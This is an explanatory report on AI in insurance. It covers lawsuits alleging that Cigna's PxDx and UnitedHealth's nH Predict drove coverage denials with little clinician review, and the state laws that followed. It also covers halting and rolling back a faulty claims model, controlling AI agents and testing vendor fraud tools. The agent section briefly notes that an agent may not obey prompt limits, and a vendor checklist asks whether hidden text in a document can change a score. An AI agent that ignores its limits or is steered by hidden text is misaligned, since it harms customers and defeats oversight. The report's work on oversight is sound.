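A second reviewer helps even less if they see the first reviewer's decision, or if both have seen the same machine score. Beck and colleagues point out that agreement between people who worked from the same machine suggestions can overstate the quality of their work. Insurers should therefore give the second reviewer the file without the score or the first decision, and choose someone who knows the subject in which the first reviewer misses the largest share of errors.

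## Human review of health coverage denials

In US health insurance, doctors and nurses review decisions that can leave a patient with a large bill or without care. In two lawsuits, patients allege that software made decisions their insurers had promised to leave to clinicians. No court has yet decided whether either insurer broke the law.

### How utilisation review works

In utilisation review, a health insurer decides whether care is medically necessary, and therefore whether to pay for it. The review can happen before treatment (called prior authorisation), during a stay in a hospital or nursing facility, or after treatment, when the bill arrives. Patients may go without treatment if the insurer refuses to pay beforehand, and a refusal during a stay may force a family to choose between taking the patient home and paying for the bed.

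Traditionally, staff enter the claim, a nurse screens it, and a medical director, who is a doctor employed by the insurer, decides whether to approve it. Many states require a medical director to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) quoted former executives who said that processing a denial this way could cost a few hundred dollars.

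Insurers can use algorithms at several points in a coverage review. Some algorithms compare the treatment with the diagnosis and approve claims where the two match. Others predict how long a patient will need care, which can influence when a nurse checks the file and whether a doctor sees it.

### Cigna and PxDx

PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, is a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for particular conditions. If a claim's diagnosis code is not on the list for that procedure, the system marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director.

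ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal documents and interviews that the doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening patient files. They refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One medical director refused 121,000. Reviewing each of those for five minutes would have taken about five years of full-time work.

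Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, told the reporters that PxDx denials were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". He defended the system as a cheap way to find claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. Before PxDx, Cigna often paid small claims because reviewing them cost more than the treatment. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and estimated that it would then refuse 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per refused claim, so the saving depended on each review costing very little.

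Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It says PxDx speeds up payment of correctly coded claims and never denies care, because the review happens after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure and says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) admits using PxDx to judge medical necessity but denies that it is an "algorithm". Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that Cigna has also said only a small subset of services goes through PxDx.

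Muney and Cigna disagree about whether anyone reviewed the claims. But even Cigna's list of what its doctors saw does not include the patient's medical records, so the two sides may agree on more of the facts than their language suggests. They may disagree mainly about whether checking a code against a policy counts as a medical decision.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California issued the first substantial ruling, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The ruling does not establish how PxDx worked, because a court deciding a motion to dismiss generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. Cigna argued that it had kept its promise that a medical director would decide, because medical directors used the system. The court held that the promise could not be read to let an algorithm decide as long as a doctor "pushes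 the button". It added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim, as the plaintiffs alleged, could not even oversee the algorithm.

The court made one factual finding in Cigna's favour, that three of the six plaintiffs, including the woman the case is named after, had not had their claims denied through PxDx. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that these three had none, and the plaintiffs offered no contrary evidence.

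The court dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits but allowed claims that Cigna had breached its duties under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans, and violated California's unfair competition law. By August 2026 two plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed that the plaintiffs apply by 29 October for class certification, which would let them represent everyone in the same position, and that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027. Under the court's earlier schedule, the trial is set for 30 November 2027. A similar case in Connecticut shares documents and witnesses with this one.

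### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The second dispute concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. The patients had left hospital for skilled nursing facilities, which provide daily nursing or rehabilitation. From July 2019, UnitedHealth's plans used a company called naviHealth to review these stays. The company, which also serves other insurers, was an outside vendor until a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it in May 2020.

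naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with similar past patients. It estimates how long she will stay, how much therapy she will need, how far she will recover and where she is likely to go afterwards.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes how staff use these estimates. About 1,500 care coordinators (nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals) review continuing stays. They use nH Predict to plan a patient's discharge and to help set dates for checking whether the patient still qualifies. Coordinators may extend coverage but not end it. If they cannot tell whether a stay is still necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who reviews the patient's clinical information and decides.

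The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict replaced those doctors. UnitedHealth denies this and says that its medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool. It adds that coordinators stopped using the tool for prior authorisation in May 2023.

Even if UnitedHealth's account is accurate, the tool could affect the number of denials. Coordinators may refer more cases if the tool leads them to check patients earlier. Suppose the doctors refuse 30% of the cases they receive. If referrals rise from 1,000 to 2,000 and the cases are similar, refusals rise from 300 to 600, even though no doctor has seen a prediction. Some of the extra refusals might be correct, but an insurer that examined only the doctors' work would miss the tool's influence.

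According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), US Senate investigators reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care, meaning care after a hospital stay, more than doubled after it began using the company naviHealth and the tool nH Predict. Because UnitedHealth began using both at the same time, the increase could have come from closer review by naviHealth's staff. Post-acute care also includes rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where naviHealth does not use nH Predict.

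The legal claims are narrower than the public argument. The judge held that the Medicare Act displaced several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims, but allowed two contract claims to proceed because UnitedHealth's coverage documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The patients can sue over that promise but cannot use these claims to argue that Medicare's rules entitled them to more care, so an insurer that had promised less might have faced no claim.

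In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what savings the company expected in post-acute care when it bought naviHealth, and whether anyone designed the tool to replace doctors' decisions. The order also covers the records of UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board and the performance, pay and disciplinary records of care coordinators. The coordinators' records may matter most because they could show whether managers punished staff who let patients stay longer than predicted. The plaintiffs will not get the source code or the underlying data. The court did not decide whether the tool made coverage decisions.

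Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to apply for class certification and set a trial-ready date of 6 December 2027. According to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), one measure of damages is how much members overpaid for plans that did not deliver what they promised. UnitedHealth wants to respond with a filed-rate defence, which generally prevents courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has approved. In the *Joint Status Report* (2025), UnitedHealth also reserved the arguments that the patients had not completed Medicare's appeal process and had sued the wrong companies.

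### What appeal reversals can prove

The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that more than 90% of the denials that patients appeal are reversed, and critics often quote this figure as the tool's error rate. Paul Kidwell of the Connecticut Hospital Association similarly said of insurers generally that most denials are overturned when providers appeal (Villalonga-Vivoni, 2025, *CT bill would prohibit AI use by health insurers*).

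A high reversal rate is good evidence that something is wrong with the denials that people appeal, but it can't be used as the error rate for all denials, because few people appeal and those who do are not a random sample. Cigna estimated in an internal document that 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. The complaint against Cigna alleges that roughly 0.2% of policyholders appeal, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*.

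Suppose 80% of appeals succeed. Out of 300,000 denials, an appeal rate of 5% would lead to 12,000 reversals, or 4% of all denials, while an appeal rate of 0.2% would lead to 480, or 0.16%. In either case, the denials that nobody appealed might be almost all right or almost all wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate among appeals would overstate the share of all denials that were wrong. But many people with strong cases will pay a $350 bill to avoid the trouble of appealing.

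A reversal does not always mean the first reviewer made a mistake. Cigna says its medical directors overturn denials when they receive information that shows a test was necessary. In such cases, the first decision may have been reasonable given what the claim contained, although the insurer could have asked for more information before denying it.

A low reversal rate would also prove little. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had found a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid. An insurer that counted only its internal appeals would have recorded this denial as correct.

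To estimate the error rate, independent clinicians would need to decide a random sample of all denials again without seeing the first decision. If they disagreed with 60 of 400 denials, the true rate of disagreement would probably be between 12% and 19%. Neither lawsuit has yet produced such an estimate.

### The laws that followed

Section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, added rules for any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" that an insurer uses in utilisation review. Cigna's objection to the word "algorithm" therefore matters less, because PxDx is clearly a software tool.

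Under SB 1120, a tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The clinician must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The tool may not base its output solely on data about a group of patients. The law covers reviews before, during and after treatment.

Other states followed in 2025, and two of their laws took effect in 2026. The table compares them with the federal rules for Medicare Advantage.

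| Rule and start date | Who must decide a denial | Individual circumstances | Disclosure and inspection | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120, January 2025 | A physician or other competent licensed professional | Required | Written policies must describe the tool's use and oversight; regulators may inspect it | Department of Managed Health Care and Department of Insurance |
| Texas SB 815, September 2025 | A clinician; an automated system may not make an adverse decision "wholly or partly" | Older state law requires criteria that allow exceptions case by case | The state may audit the system at any time | Department of Insurance |
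| Maryland HB 820, October 2025 | A clinician; the tool may not deny, delay or modify care | Required | Insurers report whether they used a tool in adverse decisions; the tool is open to inspection | Maryland Insurance Administration |
| Nebraska LB 77, January 2026 | An algorithm may not be the sole basis for a denial | No separate duty in the AI clause | Insurers tell the regulator, providers, members and the public that they use AI | Department of Insurance |
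| Arizona HB 2175, July 2026 | A medical director, who must review each denial individually | Covered by the duty to use independent medical judgement | No separate duty about AI | Department of Insurance and Financial Institutions |
| Medicare Advantage rules, January 2024 | A physician or other professional with relevant expertise | Required, including medical history and clinical notes | Insurers give reasons for a denial and publish their own coverage criteria | Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) |

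Nebraska's test is the easiest to satisfy, because an insurer can argue that a doctor's signature supplies a second basis for the decision. The Texas test looks the strictest, but how strict it is depends on how "partly" is interpreted. A system that marks a claim for denial has arguably made part of the decision, though an insurer would probably reply that the system only sorted the files.

CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, said in February 2024 guidance that an insurer may use a tool to predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end coverage based on the prediction alone. The insurer must reassess the patient and find that she no longer qualifies. In November 2024 the agency proposed some further safeguards on AI, but it left them out of its final rule in April 2025.

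These laws protect different groups of patients, so two people with the same insurer's name on their cards can have different rights to human review. Federal law displaces most state regulation of Medicare Advantage, so SB 1120 would do little for the patients in the nH Predict case. ERISA also largely exempts employers from state insurance law if they pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to administer them.

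In early 2025, Saud Anwar, a state senator in Connecticut, where Cigna has its headquarters, proposed prohibiting health insurers from using AI to determine patient care. The insurers' association replied that all its members rely on a "Human-in-the-Loop" for critical decisions, Villalonga-Vivoni reported. That reply does not address concerns about Cigna's PxDx system, which also had a human in the loop.

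On 16 September 2026, Connecticut announced rules on AI for the State Employee Health Plan and the Partnership Plan, which other public employers can join. Together the plans serve more than 270,000 members (Udoma, 2026, *CT regulates the use of AI in state health plans*). The state comptroller's office runs both plans, so it can presumably enforce the rules through its contracts with the companies that administer them. The comptroller, Sean Scanlon, wants legislators to enact similar rules for all state-regulated health plans (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*). Until they do, members of the two plans may have protections that people in private plans lack.

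### Whether a clinician's decision is enough

California's older rule requiring a clinician to make the decision did not prevent Cigna's doctors from signing denials in batches under its PxDx system. Cigna still argues that it complied. The rule gave patients grounds to sue, but the court did not rule on it until March 2025, more than a decade after Cigna adopted the system.

The same duty might have made no difference in the nH Predict case. UnitedHealth says a doctor made every denial, in which case it already complied. The plaintiffs say the company broke its promise that clinicians would decide. A law requiring the same thing would add a penalty, and perhaps a regulator with the power to investigate, but the doctors' signatures would look the same whichever account is true.

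A rule on review time would easily have caught PxDx. Doctors could get around a fixed minimum, but a rule could instead require insurers to report how many cases each doctor handled. Cigna already sent its medical directors these totals for PxDx in a monthly scorecard. Reporting them would have shown a regulator, even one without medical training, that there was a problem, since one doctor had refused 121,000 claims in two months. Review time would reveal much less about nH Predict, because a medical director might spend 20 careful minutes on a file that reached her only because a prediction had set the date of the check.

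An evidence rule would go further because it would make denials more expensive. If a doctor had been required to open the patient's records and name the fact that made a test unnecessary, Cigna would have had to request records for most PxDx claims. By the former executives' figures, a full review costs more than the $135 Cigna expected to save on each nerve test it refused, so it would probably have gone back to paying for most of them. Some of those tests would have been unnecessary, and everyone's premiums would have covered them. Muney's argument that members benefit when insurers refuse wasteful care is serious, but it assumes the list can identify waste without anyone looking at the patient.

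SB 1120 comes close to an evidence rule by requiring the clinician to consider the patient's history and circumstances, but it does not specify what would prove that she did. Because a diagnosis code is a small part of that history, an insurer could claim that considering the code was enough. A rule requiring a sentence about the individual patient, with a reference to the page it came from, would be harder to satisfy in bulk. But software can now write such sentences convincingly, so someone would still have to check a sample against the records.

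An audit is the most useful addition for nH Predict. Without the source code that the court withheld, auditors could still compare the day coverage ended with the day the tool had predicted, both for patients whose coordinators saw the prediction and for similar patients whose coordinators did not. If coverage ended within a day of the prediction for 60% of the patients whose coordinators saw it and 25% of the others, the prediction would be influencing decisions, whoever signed them. Clinicians would then need to judge a random sample of the denials, because a prediction can influence a decision and still be right.

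Texas, California and Maryland give regulators the power to inspect these tools, so regulators there can conduct such an audit but don't have to. A regulator that inspected only after complaints would face the same problem as a court that relied on appeals. It would do better to ask every insurer each year for the number of denials per reviewer and a random sample of files, and to audit first the insurers whose doctors work fastest.

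## Stopping an AI system and repairing its past decisions

A claims handler who overrides a wrong denial helps one customer, but if the model keeps making the same mistake, someone has to stop it and then find the customers it has already harmed. A stop mechanism is a technical and organisational means of halting an AI system and moving its work to a fallback process.

An imaginary travel insurer receives 1,000 lost luggage claims a week and normally denies 120 of them. Unlike Lemonade, it lets its model deny claims as well as pay them. On 2 March it installs a new version from its vendor, which reads the dates on scanned airline forms in the American order, month first. A suitcase lost on 4 March now appears to have gone missing on 3 April, after the trip ended, so the model denies the claim. Dates after the 12th cause no trouble, because there is no 13th month. On 13 April someone on the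 complaints team notices that a letter sent in March gives a loss date that was then still in the future. By then the model has denied 1,030 of 6,000 claims, about 310 more than usual.

### From the alert to the halt

An alert can come from complaints, a jump in denials, a log of an action the system had no permission to take, or signs of model drift, which is a decline in performance because the cases or the world have changed. Complaints are slow because customers first have to receive a letter and doubt it. A weekly check of the denial rate would have been much faster here. The model denied about 170 claims a week, while the normal figure is 120 and usually varies by chance by only about ten either way. The check would have triggered an alert on 9 March and prevented roughly 260 of the 310 extra denials.

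EIOPA expects insurers to use performance metrics that reveal drift or deteriorating data in time to correct the problem. It doesn't specify who may stop the system. Insurers should name one person, with a deputy for nights and holidays, who can stop it on suspicion alone. Each day she has to wait for a committee, the travel insurer wrongly denies about seven more claims. She also needs to know that nobody will punish her for a false alarm. Restarting the system is less urgent, so it can wait for a second signature.

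She can adjust or restrict the system without stopping all of it. If a predictive model drifts, the insurer might change a threshold, limit the model's use or add human review, according to a talk that Imsirovic of AM Best gave to US regulators in August, summarised in Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2026). The travel insurer could switch off automatic denials and let the model keep paying claims, which would send handlers about 170 files a week instead of 1,000. Switching off denials would not work for the image model in the motor example, because its errors are in the payments.

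The halt should also hold back decisions that the model has made but the insurer has not yet sent, such as letters waiting in a print queue. The switch should be in the insurer's own systems. Otherwise, the insurer may be unable to stop a model that runs on a vendor's servers while the vendor's help desk is closed.

### Fallback, rollback and restart

Handlers, simple rules or an older model can take over a stopped system's work, as long as the fallback does not share the fault. For example, an older claims model would make the same mistake if the error was in scanning software that supplies dates to both models.

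Before repairing the system, the insurer should save the faulty version and its logs, which it will need to find the affected customers. The technical team can then run the same claims through the old and new versions, changing one component at a time until the results differ. Rollback means returning to the last version known to work, including its settings and data connections. Someone who did not make the repair should approve the restart, after testing the system on the wrongly denied claims and on ordinary ones. The system could then handle a tenth of new claims for a week, with a person checking each result.

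DORA, the EU's digital resilience law, already requires much of this preparation. Under Article 11, insurers must test their business continuity plans at least once a year and after substantial changes to systems that support critical or important functions. Article 12 covers backups and procedures for restoring systems and data. But these articles seem to be written mainly for outages and cyberattacks. The travel insurer's model was fast and available throughout, and restoring the previous night's backup would have restored the fault too. An insurer should therefore add a scenario to its yearly test in which the system runs normally but gives wrong answers.

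For the same reason, it is unclear when the insurer has to tell its supervisor. Article 19 of DORA requires insurers to report major technology incidents, but the law defines an incident as an event that compromises the security of the insurer's systems, and a misread date may not qualify. The AI Act is clearer about life and health underwriting. From December 2027, an insurer with reason to think a high-risk system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed, must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities (Article 26(5)). The travel insurer would be wise to call its supervisor anyway, since 310 customers will soon receive letters admitting a mistake.

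### What stopping costs

Suppose the travel insurer's handlers can process 300 claims a week by hand. If it halts the whole system, 700 claims a week go unanswered, and after three weeks 2,100 customers are waiting. The repaired model could clear that backlog in an afternoon, but if diagnosis takes three months, the backlog grows to 9,100. Halting only the denials creates no backlog, because the handlers have time to process those 170 files.

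A full halt delays claims for 700 people a week to prevent about 50 wrong denials. That may still be a reasonable trade for lost luggage, since a late payment does less harm than a denial that most people never challenge. It would be a bad trade for a health insurer that approves operations in advance, because the delay itself can injure a patient. A better fallback for that insurer may be to approve requests automatically for a few days and accept the cost.

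These figures also depend on handlers still knowing how to assess a claim. After three years of checking a model's answers, some will have forgotten, and newer staff may never have learned. The written procedure may refer to a form that no longer exists. An insurer can maintain this skill by having staff decide a small share of claims without the model every week. If those claims are a random sample, the insurer can also use them to estimate how often the model is wrong, which justifies some of the extra staff time. Turning the model off for a few hours on an ordinary working day would test whether 300 claims a week is a realistic figure.

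### Finding and paying the affected customers

Stopping the model does not help the people it has already refused. EIOPA normally accepts a standard complaints procedure, but that is not enough for an error of this kind. The insurer has to look for the affected customers itself, because if it waited for complaints and only 24 of the 310 customers complained, the other 286 would remain unpaid.

1. **Fix the period.** The insurer takes the start date from the log of version changes, since the first complaint came much later. It also tests a few claims from February, in case the fault is older than the new version.
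2. **Run the claims again.** It puts all 6,000 claims through the corrected version, using the inputs it recorded at the time. The result changes for 310 denials and stays the same for 720.
3. **Have people decide.** Handlers read the 310 files, at 40 minutes each. They find that 290 claims are payable and that 20 lack a receipt, which nobody had requested because the denial closed the file.
4. **Check the rest.** They also open 150 of the other 720 denials at random. If all 150 are correct, up to about a dozen of the 720 could still be wrong. If even one is wrong, they should open the remainder.
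5. **Pay and explain.** At an average of €420, the 290 payments come to €121,800, plus interest. The letter says that the insurer made a mistake, and customers do not have to apply or sign away any rights. The insurer asks the other 20 for their receipts.
6. **Correct what followed from the denial.** A wrong denial may have raised a renewal price or entered a database that other insurers consult. It may also be in the data for training the next model, which would then learn to repeat it.
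7. **Record the repair.** Each file shows the old decision, the version that made it, the new decision, the person responsible and the date of payment.

The handlers already deal with 170 new files a week and have time for 130 more, so they can finish the 310 in under three weeks. The insurer may also find a few claims that the model paid only because it misread the date. The insurer would do best to let those customers keep the money, because they did nothing wrong and recovering it would probably cost more than the amount recovered.

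### When the insurer did not keep the logs

The second step works only if the insurer knows which version decided each claim and what information that version had. Without a record of the inputs, the insurer cannot tell that the model read 4 March as 3 April. Running the claims again on today's data may not reproduce the error, because customers have since corrected their details and the vendor may have replaced the scanning software. The insurer then has to reopen many more files by hand. The table uses the earlier figure of €40 per review.

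| What the insurer kept | Denials to reopen | Handlers' time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version, inputs and result for every claim | 310 | 207 hours | €12,400 |
| Only the dates when versions changed | 1,030 | 687 hours | €41,200 |
| No version history, so it checks a full year | 6,550 | 4,367 hours | €262,000 |

If the insurer has also deleted the scanned forms, it has to ask customers to send them again. Many will have thrown the forms away or will ignore the request, so some of the 290 would never receive their money.

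The records that EIOPA suggests cover the model's data, methods and code and significant changes to the system, but not individual decisions, so an insurer could keep all of them and still be unable to name the customers whom the March version refused. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have logs, which must be kept for at least six months. That is long enough if someone notices a six-week fault in April, but not if it comes to light the following winter. It is sensible to keep the logs for as long as customers can challenge the decision, which also gives the insurer a reason under data protection law for keeping personal data that long.

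### Why agents are harder to stop

The travel insurer's model only decided claims, and other software sent the letters and the money. An AI agent might read the form, decide the claim, update the record, write to the customer and make the payment. If someone halts it between the last two steps, the customer has a letter promising money that nobody will send. If someone halts it after the payment but before it closes the file, the fallback process may pay again. Imsirovic's list of controls for agents therefore includes logs of their actions and a way to return the process to a safe state, as well as permissions, task boundaries, escalation, rollback and the ability to stop them.

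The surest way to stop an agent is to withdraw its access to the payment and record systems, which works even if the agent's software fails to respond to a command to halt. Undoing the agent's actions is harder, because reinstalling an earlier version does not recall an email or restore a deleted file. Staff have to reverse the actions one at a time, where they can. Agents may also keep memory between tasks. If an agent has stored a wrong instruction, such as "this airline writes dates with the month first", an earlier version that reads the same memory will make the same mistake.

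Coverager reports that audience members at the August meeting compared an agent to a non-human employee who needs supervision, defined authority and a tested shutdown process. The comparison is helpful on authority, but an agent that misunderstands the rules could mishandle thousands of files in a morning, while a new employee might mishandle 20. Much of the protection therefore has to be in place before the agent starts work.

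| Limit set in advance | Example | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent can read the claims archive but cannot delete anything | Harm from actions it may take |
| Cap on each payment | €2,000 | Many smaller payments |
| Cap on total payments | €100,000 a day | Wrong denials, which cost the insurer nothing |
| Cap on denials | The agent pauses after 30 in a day | Slow errors; the travel insurer's model averaged about 25 |
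| Approval for irreversible steps | A person confirms before the agent cancels a policy | Approval without reading |

A cap on single payments, probably the first limit most insurers would think of, is weak by itself. An agent that wrongly made 3,000 payments of €1,900 would stay under a €2,000 cap and spend €5.7 million. Ordinary code outside the agent should enforce all these limits, because the agent may not follow an instruction in its prompt. Hard stops worked best in Singh and Bhowmick's underwriting test for the same reason. Cancelling a policy belongs among the irreversible steps because the customer may have a fire before the insurer reinstates the policy.

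Most insurers have little experience of stopping an AI system or repairing its past decisions. Imsirovic said the agents he currently encounters mostly do lower-stakes work such as research and answering common questions, though he expected that to change within a year.

### New York's questions and Connecticut's proposal

Two state regulators addressed AI agents within days of each other. In the week of 30 November 2026, the New York State Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks as well as insurers, asked companies how they use AI agents that deal with consumers. One of the request's four groups of questions covers agents' actions and controls, and the others cover uses and risks, data, and cybersecurity, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026). The request imposes no duties on insurers, but Kaitlin Asrow, the department's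 acting superintendent, said the answers would inform future policy.

The department has also noticed that consumers use their own AI agents to compare prices, make purchases and cancel subscriptions. An insurer cannot stop a customer's agent. If an agent tries to cancel a home insurance policy by mistake, the insurer can protect against the error only through its own procedures, for instance by asking the customer to confirm before the cancellation takes effect.

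The Connecticut proposal that Rodriguez reported on 4 December would go further by requiring insurers to test AI in underwriting and claims continually and to have mechanisms to halt unauthorised AI actions. The second requirement would oblige an insurer to decide what each system may do, because otherwise it could not tell which actions were unauthorised. Such mechanisms would help with an agent that deletes files or exceeds its payment cap, but much less with the travel insurer's model, which had full authority to deny claims and denied the wrong ones.

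Catching that kind of error would depend on the testing requirement, and insurers already disagree about what testing means. Connecticut's insurance commissioner, Josh Hershman, discussed in an interview with Zinnia, an insurance software company, how the ambiguous word "testing" in the existing model bulletin leaves insurers unable to act. Making the testing continual does not settle what to test or how many errors are too many. The travel insurer could have tested its model on typed forms every day and found nothing wrong, while a weekly count of denials would have revealed the fault on 9 March.

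## Testing a vendor's model before and during use

The travel insurer installed the new version of its vendor's model without testing it on old claims. If it had first run 200 closed claims through both versions, about ten would have changed from payment to denial, and anyone reading those ten files would probably have noticed the dates. An insurer can run this kind of test without knowing how the model works internally. It needs to test a system before buying it and again whenever the system changes.

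### What to find out before buying

EIOPA expects an insurer to obtain information and assurances from a vendor about a system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations, and about the data used to train and test it. Purchased data should meet the same quality standards as the insurer's own. The Connecticut Insurance Department also wants insurers to conduct due diligence on vendors' data as well as their systems. IAIS adds checks on the vendor's own suppliers and on how the vendor transmits, stores and encrypts data.

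For a motor fraud tool, the questions might look like this.

| Subject | Question for the vendor | Answer that should worry the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which claims and decisions did you design it for? | Card payments, with some later changes |
| Training and test data | Whose claims, from which countries and years, and who decided which were fraudulent? | "Industry data", with no dates |
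| Known limits | On which claims does it do worst? | None |
| Customer groups | How often does it flag honest customers of different ages and in different areas? | One overall figure |
| Security | Who can read our claims, and can hidden text in a document change the score? | We have never tried |
| Sub-suppliers | Whose language model, data and servers do you depend on? | We use the latest version of everything |

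Some vendors will be unable to answer an insurer's questions about their models. IAIS notes that several makers of language models reportedly do not disclose their training data, so a vendor that builds on one of these models may not know what data it was trained on. The law firm Torys, in *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23* (2025), warns that many AI vendors may not yet have the validation and reporting that Canada's supervisor will expect.

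A vendor's answers to an insurer's questions may not be enough. Under New York guidance summarised in the law firm Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Adopts AI Guidance* (2024), insurers should analyse AI systems and outside consumer data for unlawful discrimination. They should also demonstrate actuarial validity, which means showing that the data relates to the risk. An insurer that buys a lifestyle score for underwriting would need that evidence for its own use of the score.

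### Why a vendor's results may not carry over

Overall accuracy is nearly useless for judging a fraud tool. If 2% of claims are fraudulent, a model that never flags anything is 98% accurate. *TNF based Spectral Embedding for Effective Application of Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2026) trained five common types of model on motor claims without correcting for the rarity of fraud. The models correctly classified more than 90% of honest claims but caught less than 20% of fraudulent ones, and a very high share of the claims they flagged were honest.

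An insurer should therefore ask for the detection rate, which is the share of frauds the tool flags, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of honest claims it flags. Even these rates can mislead, because the share of flags that are right also depends on how common fraud is. Suppose the detection rate is 80% and the false alarm rate is 5%. If one claim in ten in the vendor's test data is fraudulent, 64% of the flags are right. At an insurer where one claim in 50 is fraudulent, only 24.6% are right.

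The rates themselves can also get worse in a new setting. Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine, where researchers test models on patients from other sources. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026), a model found 76.2% of cases in its original population and 68.7% in an outside one. The share of its flags that were correct fell from 43.8% to 22.3%. Diabetes was less common in the outside population, and one dataset defined it by laboratory tests while the other used people's own reports. Similarly, one insurer may record fraud only after a confession, while another may record it whenever a customer withdraws a suspicious claim.

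Vendors often test on cases they set aside from the same source as the training data, which makes the test easier. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) describes a tuberculosis model that was nearly perfect on such cases and much weaker on two outside groups of X-rays. The paper also does not count another model's result as independent, because that model's training had included the test dataset. An insurer that contributes to a shared fraud database could have the same problem, because the vendor may have trained on the claims the insurer plans to use for testing. Claims that closed after the vendor's training data ends are safer for testing.

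A sound model may do worse in an insurer's test if the insurer's claims differ from the vendor's data. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) examined four hospitals where a model seemed to do worse than at its original site. At three of them, the gap shrank or disappeared when the researchers counted only patients similar to the original ones. An insurer could look for the same pattern in its own claims. If its collision claims resemble the vendor's data and its theft claims don't, for example, it could use the tool only for collision claims.

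### A fraud tool tried on 20,000 closed claims

Suppose a motor insurer has 20,000 closed claims, 400 of them fraudulent, and a vendor promises 80% detection and 5% false alarms. Before testing the model on these claims, the insurer writes down the results it would accept, as IAIS suggests. It also removes everything that staff added after the first day of each claim, because an investigator's notes would reveal whether the claim was fraudulent.

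| | Vendor's promise | Result on the insurer's claims |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds found, of 400 | 320 (80%) | 240 (60%) |
| Honest claims flagged, of 19,600 | 980 (5%) | 1,568 (8%) |
| Total flags | 1,300 | 1,808 |
| Share of flags that are right | 24.6% | 13.3% |
| Investigators' time, at two hours a flag | 2,600 hours | 3,616 hours |
| Time per fraud found | 8.1 hours | 15.1 hours |

With 400 frauds in the test, the tool's true detection rate on claims like these is probably between 55% and 65%, so chance cannot explain the shortfall.

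The investigators would do 39% more work and find a quarter fewer frauds than the vendor promised. If the insurer had hired enough people for 2,600 hours of work, the investigators would have to leave 508 flags unread or cut each investigation from two hours to 86 minutes. Raising the score that triggers a flag would reduce the workload, but the tool would then miss more than the 160 frauds it already misses.

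For honest customers, the chance of a flag rises from one in 20 to about one in 12. Each of the 1,568 honest customers flagged may wait weeks for a repair and answer questions that imply dishonesty. Investigators should know that about 87% of the people they question are innocent, because the label "high fraud risk" suggests the opposite.

One group may also fare much worse than the average. Suppose 4,000 of the honest claims came from people in their first year with the insurer, and the tool flagged 640 of them, or 16%. It flagged 928 of the other 15,600 honest claims, or 6%. The tool would fail equalised odds, one of the fairness measures in the annex to EIOPA's opinion. That measure requires honest customers in every group to have the same chance of being flagged, and fraudsters in every group to have the same chance of being detected. New customers may include many young drivers and recent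 immigrants, so the insurer should check those groups too, if it lawfully holds the data.

The 400 frauds are a problem because they are only the ones that somebody found. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, point out that insurers establish fraud only in claims they investigate. Some of the 1,568 "false" alarms may therefore be frauds that the insurer once paid. The insurer could have investigators reread a random sample of 200 of these claims. If 10 were fraudulent, the estimate for the whole group would be about 78, and the share of correct flags would rise from 13.3% to 17.6%.

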